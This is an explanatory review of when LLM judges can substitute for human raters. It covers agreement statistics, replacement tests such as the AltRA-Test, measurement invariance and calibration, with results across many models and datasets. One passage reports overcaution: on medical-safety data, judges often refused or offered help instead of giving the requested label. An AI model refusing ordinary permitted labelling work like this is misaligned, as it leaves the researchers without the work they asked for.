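# Predicting where LLM judges can stand in for human judgment

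## What does it mean for an LLM judge to stand in for people?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, or to choose the better of two, in place of a human rater. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish three uses: testing how well a system performs, giving a model feedback during training, and labelling data. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues note in *LLJ Cards* (2026) that the practice has also spread from computer science into the social sciences. How closely a judge's verdicts match people's depends heavily on the kind of task. Predicting where a judge can stand in for people therefore requires first specifying its job, since the phrase covers several different ones.

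Judges work in two main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a typical prompt, with a scale from 0 to 100 and instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The scale and these written criteria make up the rubric. In pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Most preference collection uses pairwise choice, while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute number, such as grading a student's proof, the task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

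Each format has drawbacks. With pairwise choice, the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairings for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The judge may also show position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so careful studies run every pair in both orders. Pointwise scoring needs only one verdict per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

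LLM judges came into use because open-ended questions have no single reference answer for a program to check against, and human ratings are slow and costly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They collected answers from six chatbots to the 80 questions in their test set, MT-Bench, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. When both raters gave a clear verdict, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of comparisons, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%.

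That 2023 result, usually quoted as "over 80%", is now dated, and it excluded ties. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random verdicts would have scored 50% without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4 had covered about 70% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement when ties were excluded and about half when they were counted.

### Four jobs

A panel is the group of people whose ratings a study compares with the judge's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that a judge can agree tolerably well with one panel and hardly at all with another on the same texts, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which panel was used. Even with a fixed panel, a judge might have to replace one member, reproduce the panel's average rating, rank a set of systems as the panel would, or reproduce the spread of its opinions.

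Suppose four people score three answers from 1 to 5, and three judges do the same.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Persons 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel average | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge X | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge Y | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge Z | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Judge X matches the average score on every answer but never gives a score that any person gave. Judge Y could replace person 1 unnoticed, but it scores up to two points above the average and does not distinguish A from B. Judge Z ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a full point too low. Each judge gives only one score per answer, so none of them shows that the panel disagrees most about B.

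The same thing happens with real judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models re-judged 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet it ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did, putting 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order. (Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, was 0.89.) This is probably because a single vote is noisy, and much of the noise cancels out over a hundred or so votes per pair.

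Averaging cancels only random error, though. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, which means it ordered 15 of the 36 pairs wrongly. So a judge that agrees weakly with people on single items may also rank systems badly, and even a good ranking can overstate a judge's ability. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, points out that a high correlation is easy to reach when the set of systems is large and varied, even for a judge that cannot tell apart the top contenders, which are often the only systems a developer cares about.

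Single human votes are hard for any judge to predict. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges re-judged 1,460 battles from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share a bias or the voters are idiosyncratic, and one vote per battle is not enough data to tell which.

Of these jobs, researchers least often test predicting the spread of human judgments, and some of what makes models better at other tasks may make them worse at this one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that reasoning learned from rewards for verifiably correct answers made models worse at predicting disagreement on the items where people disagreed most. The choice of job also changes which judge looks best. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold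 Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments. Using the usual validation method, which reduces the human ratings to one "correct" label per item, they picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked when they allowed for several reasonable labels.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) presents it as a basic check on a judge, and it has an obvious weakness: when one label is common, two raters who pay no attention at all will often coincide. Cohen's kappa takes this luck out:

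κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance.

Two raters who each call 90 of 100 answers good, and who give the same verdict on 84, agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. By chance alone, both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Each rater rejected ten answers, but they rejected only two of the same ones, compared with the one expected by chance. If each had called half the answers good, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

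Krippendorff's alpha does similar work for any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the label frequencies)

On a graded scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Both coefficients can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. On one of the 14 tasks, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.37. With so few positive cases, a single changed label can change alpha a lot, so the low value is decent evidence that the 90% agreement showed little, but only weak evidence that the coders were careless.

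*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the MT-Bench comparisons. The judges matched the human label on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because an 85% match with two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the percentages exclude every comparison that the human called a tie.

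The Pearson correlation, r, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, so constant harshness doesn't affect it. Judge Z in the table is wrong about every answer but correlates perfectly with the panel average. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, illustrate the same problem with a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Correlation also fails to detect when a judge keeps its scores too close to the middle of the scale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that, on an objective rubric, the judges' scores ran in nearly the right direction but used a narrower range than people's did.

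The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or from error. In its absolute-agreement form, a rater who scores more harshly than the others lowers it. The ICC can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several, and it is usually much higher for the average. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) already had a very high mean pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the ICC for their average was 0.996.

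### The matched human baseline

Whether an LLM judge agrees well with a human panel depends on how well a person would do. An alpha of 0.28 between judge and panel is very poor if a person would get 0.8 and rather good if a person would get 0.2. Human–human agreement, meaning how far the panel members agree with one another on the same items, is often the wrong baseline, because many studies score the judge against the panel's average or median. That is an easier target than any one person's ratings, since individual quirks and slips tend to cancel out, so the comparison tends to favor the judge.

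The remedy is to hold out one person, score that person against the average or median of the rest, and repeat this for every member of the panel. This gives the matched human baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 124 Java snippets that nine students had rated for readability. The judge, Mistral Large, agreed with the students' median at an alpha of 0.28, while a held-out student agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40. The judge therefore did worse than a held-out student, though the difference is not statistically significant on so few snippets. Comparing the judge's 0.28 with the students' agreement with one another, which was 0.23, would have put the judge ahead.

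Another way to make the comparison fair is to drop the median and compare the judge with each rater individually. Treated as a tenth rater, Mistral Large agreed with individual students at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.18 between two students. The held-out method needs a large enough panel, because with three raters the held-out person is compared with only two others, whose median is hardly more stable than one opinion. He and colleagues set the minimum at four. A replacement test builds on such comparisons by checking whether replacing one annotator with the judge would lower agreement by more than a set margin.

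Zheng and colleagues compared single votes with single votes, so this mismatch doesn't affect their 85% against 81%. But the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than people. If 90% of people prefer the same answer on every question, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a random person 90% of the time, while two random people will agree only 82% of the time. The judge agrees more often because it never picks the minority's choice. That helps it predict the average opinion but prevents it from showing how opinions vary.

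### Reliability and validity

High agreement between a judge and a human panel does not establish what either is measuring. The quality a rating is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or empathy, is called its construct. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they define it, turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and obtain scores. Reliability is the consistency of those scores across repetitions or raters, and validity is the degree to which they capture the construct. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting how often a keyword occurs, which is perfectly repeatable but typically a poor measure of the concept.

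A judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would carry no information about quality. Norman and colleagues found milder cases in two models from 2025, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on test–retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again. Yet when Qwen saw every pair in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have favored each position half the time.

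Human ratings can fail in the same way, which is a problem for a method that uses them as the standard. Chehbouni and colleagues trace how differently "fluency" was measured in SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges, and in later studies. The original raters worked from a short definition, compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies gave their LLM judges other definitions or none, showed them summaries singly or in pairs, and used scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100. If the human and LLM scores correlate, it is hard to know whether both measure fluency or both reflect some broader impression of quality. A correlation is even further from establishing measurement invariance, which requires human and LLM raters to give the same score to the same level of a construct.

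### Domains and their features

A domain is a kind of judging task, defined by the material, the criterion and the people whose verdict counts. Summaries that inform a doctor's decision and summaries of books for an online forum belong to different domains because, as *LLJ Cards* argues, their stakes differ, which changes the priorities of the evaluation. The same chatbot reply belongs to one domain when a linguist checks its grammar and to another when the person who asked for comfort says whether it helped. The second verdict is a first-person rating, which is a rating by the person whose own need or conversation is at issue.

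A domain feature is a property of the domain itself that someone could in principle establish before trusting a judge there, and that might predict whether the judge will fail. One candidate is preference heterogeneity, meaning stable differences in what people want rather than rating errors. Other candidates are whether anyone can check an answer against facts or a proof, whether the rubric's standard differs from the model's own habits, which culture the standard comes from, how emotional or intimate the matter is, and whether the verdict that counts is that of experts, a crowd or one particular person. These features overlap. For example, a letter of condolence is intimate, bound to a culture and impossible to check, so if a judge failed on one, we could not tell from that failure alone which feature was responsible.

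## In which tasks do LLM judges pass a replacement test?

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, measured how much agreement between judges and people varies from task to task. They ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that people had already labelled. All of those models are now out of date, so the scores are history. These are some of the highest and lowest for GPT-4o, the best judge overall:

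| Task (dataset) | GPT-4o's agreement with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar, natural) | κ = 0.84 | – |
| Quality of reasoning on math word problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | ρ = 0.82 | – |
| Quality of machine-written recipes | ρ = 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries (QAGS) | κ = 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of Chinese–English translations (WMT 2023) | ρ = 0.17 | – |
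| Quality of chat replies, categorical labels (Topical Chat) | κ = 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Risk in medical questions and answers (Medical-safety) | κ = 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | κ = −0.24 | 0.27 |

Here κ is Cohen's kappa and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of ratings.

Some of the lowest scores reflect caution more than poor judgment. On the medical data, GPT-4o gave a usable label only about 35% of the time, because models tended to refuse or offer help instead of labeling. The study replaced the missing labels with random ones, which pulled the score toward zero. On DICES, the judges answered but tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe".

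The human ceilings also overstate how consistent people are, because each one compares a single person's ratings with an aggregate that includes those ratings. The three raters of Topical Chat agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08, yet their ceiling is 0.58. GPT-4o's 0.05 may therefore not be far below what another person would have scored.

Results can differ widely even within the same task. On English–German translation, GPT-4o's correlation with human raters was 0.63 on data from 2020, when the raters used a scale from 0 to 6, and 0.22 on data from 2023, when they used a slider from 0 to 100.

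### From a score to a verdict

None of these scores settles whether to use the judge. For example, it is unclear whether a correlation of 0.63 with professional translators is high enough for the judge to replace one of them. A replacement test is meant to answer that question with a yes or a no.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold out each annotator in turn and test whether the judge or the held-out person is closer to the remaining annotators. For category labels, closeness on an item is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numeric scores, it depends on the typical distance from their scores. They then calculate the percentage of items on which the judge was closer and the percentage on which the person was closer, counting ties toward both.

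The judge wins against that annotator if its percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, ε. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once. The test includes the allowance because human labels cost more than the judge's, and the allowance grows with that cost: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

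Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 12, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. The judge is then at least as close on 80% of the items and the person on 88%. This 8-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance for experts, so the judge wins if the person is an expert. It is not significantly smaller than the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, so the same results don't justify replacing a crowd worker. The larger allowance for experts makes sense as a budget decision, but it makes the test easiest to pass where expertise matters most.

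Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed when given a suitable prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues had used in 2023. That result doesn't prove that the judges were worse than people, because the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two expert labels each. The judge and the held-out expert were therefore usually compared with just one other person, and such noisy comparisons make the test hard to pass.

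Whether a judge passed depended on the criterion as well as the material. On photographs of skin lesions, every judge that could read images passed on questions about color, such as how many colors the lesion had, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The Statistical Turing Test checks whether a judge can replace a member of a group of annotators without changing the group's agreement too much. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) measure agreement among a group of people with alpha, replace each member in turn with the judge, and compute alpha again. The judge passes if the two values are statistically equivalent, so it fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much. They base the allowed difference on the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

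GPT-4o mini passed this test on film ratings (MovieLens) and failed on the truthfulness of political statements (PolitiFact). The paper interprets this as a contrast between matters of taste and fact-checking, but its results give that interpretation little support. On PolitiFact, alpha was 0.098 for the 43 people alone and 0.100 when the judge replaced one of them. Using random labels instead of the judge's only lowered alpha to 0.090, because replacing one person in 43 changes it very little. The judge failed because the estimates were too noisy to establish equivalence.

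### The AltRA-Test, step by step

Both of these tests need the same people to label many of the items. Crowdsourced data often lack such a group, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove the requirement. Their test, the Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations, treats the human labels on each item as an anonymous pool:

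1. Draw items at random from the evaluation set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the set (300 items in the main experiments).
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a second version of each trio, with the judge's label in place of one of the three.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human trios (R_h) and for the mixed trios (R_m).
5. Compute the margin, ε = c(1 − R_h) with c = 0.1, and the adjusted gap, R_m − R_h + ε.
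6. Repeat all of this 300 times. The judge passes if the 5% quantile of the adjusted gaps is above zero, which means that roughly 95% of the samples stayed within the margin.

Since 1 − R_h is the level of human disagreement, the judge is allowed to increase the trio's disagreement by up to 10%. The margin is therefore wider where people disagree more. In panels larger than three, one label matters less, and the margin shrinks in proportion.

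The allowance is a little more generous than 10% sounds. A trio contains three pairs of labels, and the judge belongs to two of them. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, a result that Omar and colleagues derive simplifies to:

R_m = (R_h + 2R_j) / 3

where R_j is the alpha between the judge and individual people. A 10% rise in the trio's disagreement then corresponds to a judge that disagrees with people 15% more than they disagree with one another.

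Two of the datasets show how the margin works. In Scruples, the task is to make moral judgments about real-life anecdotes. People agree at 0.38, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.062, and agreement in the mixed trios must stay above about 0.318. It was 0.45 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, higher than among people alone, but 0.27 with the small open model Gemma 3 12B. In Persuasion, the task is to judge how persuasive a text is. People agree at 0.31, so the margin is 0.069 and the limit is about 0.241. Under the default prompt, which has the judge reason before answering, agreement reached only 0.18 with the best judges.

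That 0.18 is lower than it looks because, according to the formula, a judge that assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as people, would still leave the trios at about 0.10. The two remaining people would continue to agree with each other. The three Gemini models scored below even that level, between 0.01 and 0.07. This is probably because they used a different part of the scale from the raters, rather than because they judge persuasion worse than random labelling would. Alpha counts a difference in scale use as disagreement even when the order of the texts is right.

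These averages help explain a verdict but don't decide it. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra raised agreement in the Persuasion trios to 0.27, which is inside the margin on average, but it failed because too many of the 300 samples fell outside the margin. Conversely, 12 of the passes under the default prompt came from judges that lowered agreement slightly, but reliably by less than the margin.

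Omar and colleagues checked the test's accuracy in simulations where they knew whether the judge made more or fewer errors than the simulated annotators. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were better than the annotators and about 1% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the better judges. It also did better than the two older tests in the same simulations.

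Such a check is seldom possible with real data, but one of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has independent correct labels for its images. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on these images, and eight of them passed the replacement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The choice of test still affects which judges pass. Nine of the datasets also suit the older test by Calderon and colleagues, and on those the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. The largest difference was on EPIC, a dataset about irony, where nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test.

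### Results for 18 models on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested seven proprietary models from Google and OpenAI and 11 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets cover text, images, audio and video, and each model judged only the media it can process, giving 201 judge-dataset pairs. Under the default prompt, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each judge could use the best of up to five prompting techniques, 95 passed (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several attempts at the same items and only the best counted. With the most successful single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, 83 pairs passed.

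Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. Two smaller Gemini models passed on 14 each. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, the same as Gemma 3 12B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. A selection, with each judge using its best prompt:

| Dataset and what people rated | Human alpha | Margin | Highest alpha with a judge | Judges that passed |
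|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB: star rating that a restaurant review implies | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.80 | 11 of 11 |
| SummEval: quality of news summaries | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.65 | 2 of 11 |
| DICES-350: safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.22 | 4 of 11 |
| SOMOS: quality of synthetic speech | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 7 of 7 |
| Persuasion: persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.27 | none |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech: severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.51 | none |
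| Flickr8k-Expert: quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.013 | 0.86 | none |
| Loneliness: intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.69 | none |

The pass on CEBaB is the easiest to understand because a restaurant review usually makes clear how much the writer liked the place. Even the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 could assign star ratings as consistently as people do.

The four datasets on which every judge failed have little in common. Human agreement on them ranges from 0.31 to 0.90, so disagreement among people can't be the whole explanation. The judges also failed by different amounts. On image captions, the best judge was almost exactly at the edge of a very narrow margin. On hate speech, the best judge was inside the margin on average and failed only because of the uncertainty. A larger sample might reverse that result, or it might show that the best of some fifty combinations had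 been lucky. Loneliness was the only dataset of the four on which every judge was far from passing.

### What the Loneliness and Persuasion data ask of raters

The Loneliness data consist of posts from Reddit. In *Loneliness Causes and Intensity*, three raters name the cause of the loneliness in each post and score its intensity from 1 to 5. When one user complained about the number of bots on the forum, all three chose "not lonely" and a score of 1. When a 40-year-old man wrote that he was struggling to find someone, all three gave a 3 and named the lack of a romantic relationship as the cause. The raters disagreed on another post, whose writer only wanted to wallow and did not want advice. Two chose "not lonely" and a score of 2, and the third gave a 3.

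An alpha of 0.90 is very high for a feeling that raters must infer from a few lines by a stranger. It suggests that the three raters shared a convention about what counts as a 2 or a 3, which the written instructions may not fully convey. Consistent with this, adding five worked examples to the prompt brought all 11 judges closer to the raters. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, went from 0.32 to 0.59. At least part of the judges' failure therefore comes from a lack of information about how these raters used the scale. These results don't show how much the emotional content adds to the failure.

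The best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples, was still well short of replacement, with an alpha of 0.69 for the trios that included the model. If Gemini used each score about as often as the raters did, its alpha with individual raters was roughly 0.58, compared with 0.90 between two raters.

Anthropic's Persuasion data have a very different structure. Raters scored persuasiveness on a seven-step scale. Each of the 300 items in the evaluation received three ratings, and no rater labelled more than two of them, so the 900 ratings must come from at least 450 people. Raters who label so few items have little chance to develop a shared convention, and an alpha of 0.31 is what one might expect from people who are persuaded by different things.

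Examples helped less here too. They raised GPT-5.6 Terra from 0.18 to 0.27, but they made no difference to some judges and lowered Gemma 3 4B from 0.17 to below zero. This may be because a few ratings by a few strangers reveal little about how the next stranger will react. The data can't confirm this, because each person gave too few ratings to separate lasting differences between people from passing noise.

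### When a pass means little

All seven audio judges passed on SOMOS, where people rate the quality of synthetic speech. This is weak evidence that the judges can replace human raters, because the raters barely agreed with each other (alpha = 0.05) and so had almost no common signal that a judge could preserve or distort.

The margin is also widest where people agree least, which makes the problem worse. A judge that labels at random lowers the trios' alpha by about two thirds of the human value. That would be a loss of 0.25 on Scruples, where the margin is 0.062 and the judge would fail badly, but only 0.03 on SOMOS, where the margin is 0.095 and the judge could pass.

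Omar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. A random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, a pass shows that replacing a person would change little, but this may be only because the labels carry little information.

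Five of the 20 datasets fall below the threshold. Four of them record which of two generated images, landing pages, voices or videos people prefer, and the fifth is SOMOS. No judge passed on the four hardest datasets, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16 passes must include all five below the threshold. It therefore passed on 11 of the 15 datasets where a pass is informative.

### Passing with the whole pool and failing with a group

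A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority. Under the default prompt, 49 of the 71 passing judges raised the trios' agreement above the human level. Such judges are suitable for assigning one label per item, but not for studying how opinions differ.

Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. A judge that followed the larger group often passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it reproduced the smaller group's views more accurately than that group's own members did.

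For cases like this, they offer a stricter version of the test, which fails any judge that raises agreement by more than the margin. They also suggest running the ordinary test within each group of raters, and tried this on DICES-350. In that dataset, the same 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, and they fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. GPT-4o had scored below chance on the same data in JUDGE-BENCH, but when the test used all the raters, four of the 11 newer judges passed: both GPT-5.6 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

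Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, all failed with the Latinx raters, and only Luna failed in other groups (two more). The Latinx raters had the highest agreement with one another of any group, at 0.25, so low agreement within the group can't explain why the three models failed there.

All of the failures were narrow, however, with the deciding quantile only slightly below zero. With thirteen tests per judge, a judge could also easily fail one by chance. Three judges failed on the same group, but this is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because all three were compared with the same 22 people, and any quirk in those people's ratings would have lowered every judge's result.

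## How can one tell whether a judge and people measure the same thing?

A judge that fails a replacement test may be measuring the same quality as people on a different scale, or a different quality. A correction fitted to some human ratings can fix a difference in scale, but it can't fix a judge that measures a different quality, such as politeness instead of accuracy.

The condition to test is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

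F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the construct (say, the helpfulness of an answer), g is a group, and F is the distribution of scores. Psychologists usually apply the definition to groups of test-takers, such as men and women. With judges, the groups are people and LLMs, and the condition is that equally helpful answers get the same distribution of scores from both. This condition is strict, because even a judge that was right on average would violate it if its random errors were smaller than people's.

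Researchers therefore often test weaker conditions, using a linear model:

score = intercept + loading × quality + error

A harsh rater has a low intercept. The loading is the number of points by which the score rises when quality rises by one unit. The usual levels of invariance require more and more of this model to be the same for people and the judge:

| Level | What people and the judge must share | What one may then compare |
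|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which construct | The kind of quality measured, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between items |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Configural invariance would fail if people's ratings of fluency and coherence reflected two separate qualities while the judge's ratings both reflected one overall impression. Comparing pass rates requires slightly more than scalar invariance, because a rater with larger random errors scores more items above a high pass mark by chance.

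To test the levels, one fits the model to both groups' scores with all the parameters free, then with the loadings forced to be equal, and then with the intercepts forced to be equal too. Invariance fails at the level where the fit becomes significantly worse. The test needs several scores per item, for example on several criteria, because one can't separate quality from error with a single score.

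### A perfect correlation on the wrong scale

Suppose people give three answers of quality 1, 3 and 5 those exact scores. A judge has a loading of 0.5 in every domain, but its intercept is 2 in one domain and 1 in another.

| | Quality 1 | Quality 3 | Quality 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, both domains | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge, domain A (2 + 0.5 × quality) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
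| Judge, domain B (1 + 0.5 × quality) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In domain A, the judge correlates perfectly with people but halves every difference, so a two-point improvement in people's scores is only one point in the judge's. The effect on pass rates depends on the pass mark. At a mark of 4, where the two scales agree, the judge and people both pass only the best answer. At a mark of 2, the judge passes all three answers and people pass two. At a mark of 5, people pass the best answer and the judge passes none.

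The judge's scores are more misleading when compared across the two domains. With a pass mark of 4, the judge passes the best answer in domain A and fails an equally good one in domain B. Its average score is also a full point higher in domain A, although people see no difference between the domains. Even if every answer in domain B were one unit better, the judge's average there would rise only to 3, still below its average in domain A. These problems are hard to detect from the correlation between the judge and people, which is perfect within each domain and still 0.85 across all six answers.

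### How far apart real judges are

Real judges differ in scale even more than this. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings from US workers, who had scored AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Each configuration combined a model with a way of prompting or training it. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

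All 33 configurations ordered the answers better than chance. When workers scored two answers to the same task differently, the best configuration agreed with their order 65.8% of the time, counting its ties as half. But the workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the share that judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every answer the same score. On average, Opus scored answers 3.2 points lower than the workers did. One fine-tuned model ordered the answers as well as Opus did and scored them 4.4 points higher.

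Matching the workers' average was not enough either. GPT-OSS 120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points higher than the workers', but they were less spread out and clustered near the pass mark, so it accepted 78.4% of the answers. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so we can't tell from these results whether the judge or the worker was right about any single answer. But random error in the workers' ratings could not produce an average gap of three points.

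The intercept can also shift from task to task. Lyu and Thompson switched one fine-tuned model from scoring answers singly to scoring all the answers to a task together, with worked examples in the prompt. Its correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with the workers' average score for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. This is likely because the judge then scored each answer relative to the others for the same task, which removes most of the information about whether one task went better than another. The reversal also appeared in a second dataset, under criteria fixed in advance. However, the finding covers only one model, and the occupation averages were unreliable because they were based on few ratings.

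Essay scoring shows the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) reports a pre-registered audit in which 12 judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

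To check whether people differ as much as the judges did, the audit also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 LLM judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters tend to span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the averages, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

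The loading varied too. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, as a judge with a low loading would. Part of this difference would appear with any second rater, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the first rater underrated by chance, and a second rater will tend to score those higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

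### What a correction can repair

If a judge is simply too harsh, one can use some human-scored items to estimate how far its scores fall below human scores on average, then add that difference back. Doing this with 100 essays reduced the judges' typical error in the Brazilian data from 191 points to 160. Before the correction, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 and wrongly passed 1%. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so its wrong decisions fell from more than half of the essays to about a quarter.

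This kind of correction fixes averages but adds no information about individual items. Lyu and Thompson's calibration removed almost all of the judges' average bias, yet the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Some of the rest is noise in those ratings. But a constant fitted to the human labels, without a judge, matched the overall acceptance rate about as well as the calibrated judges did.

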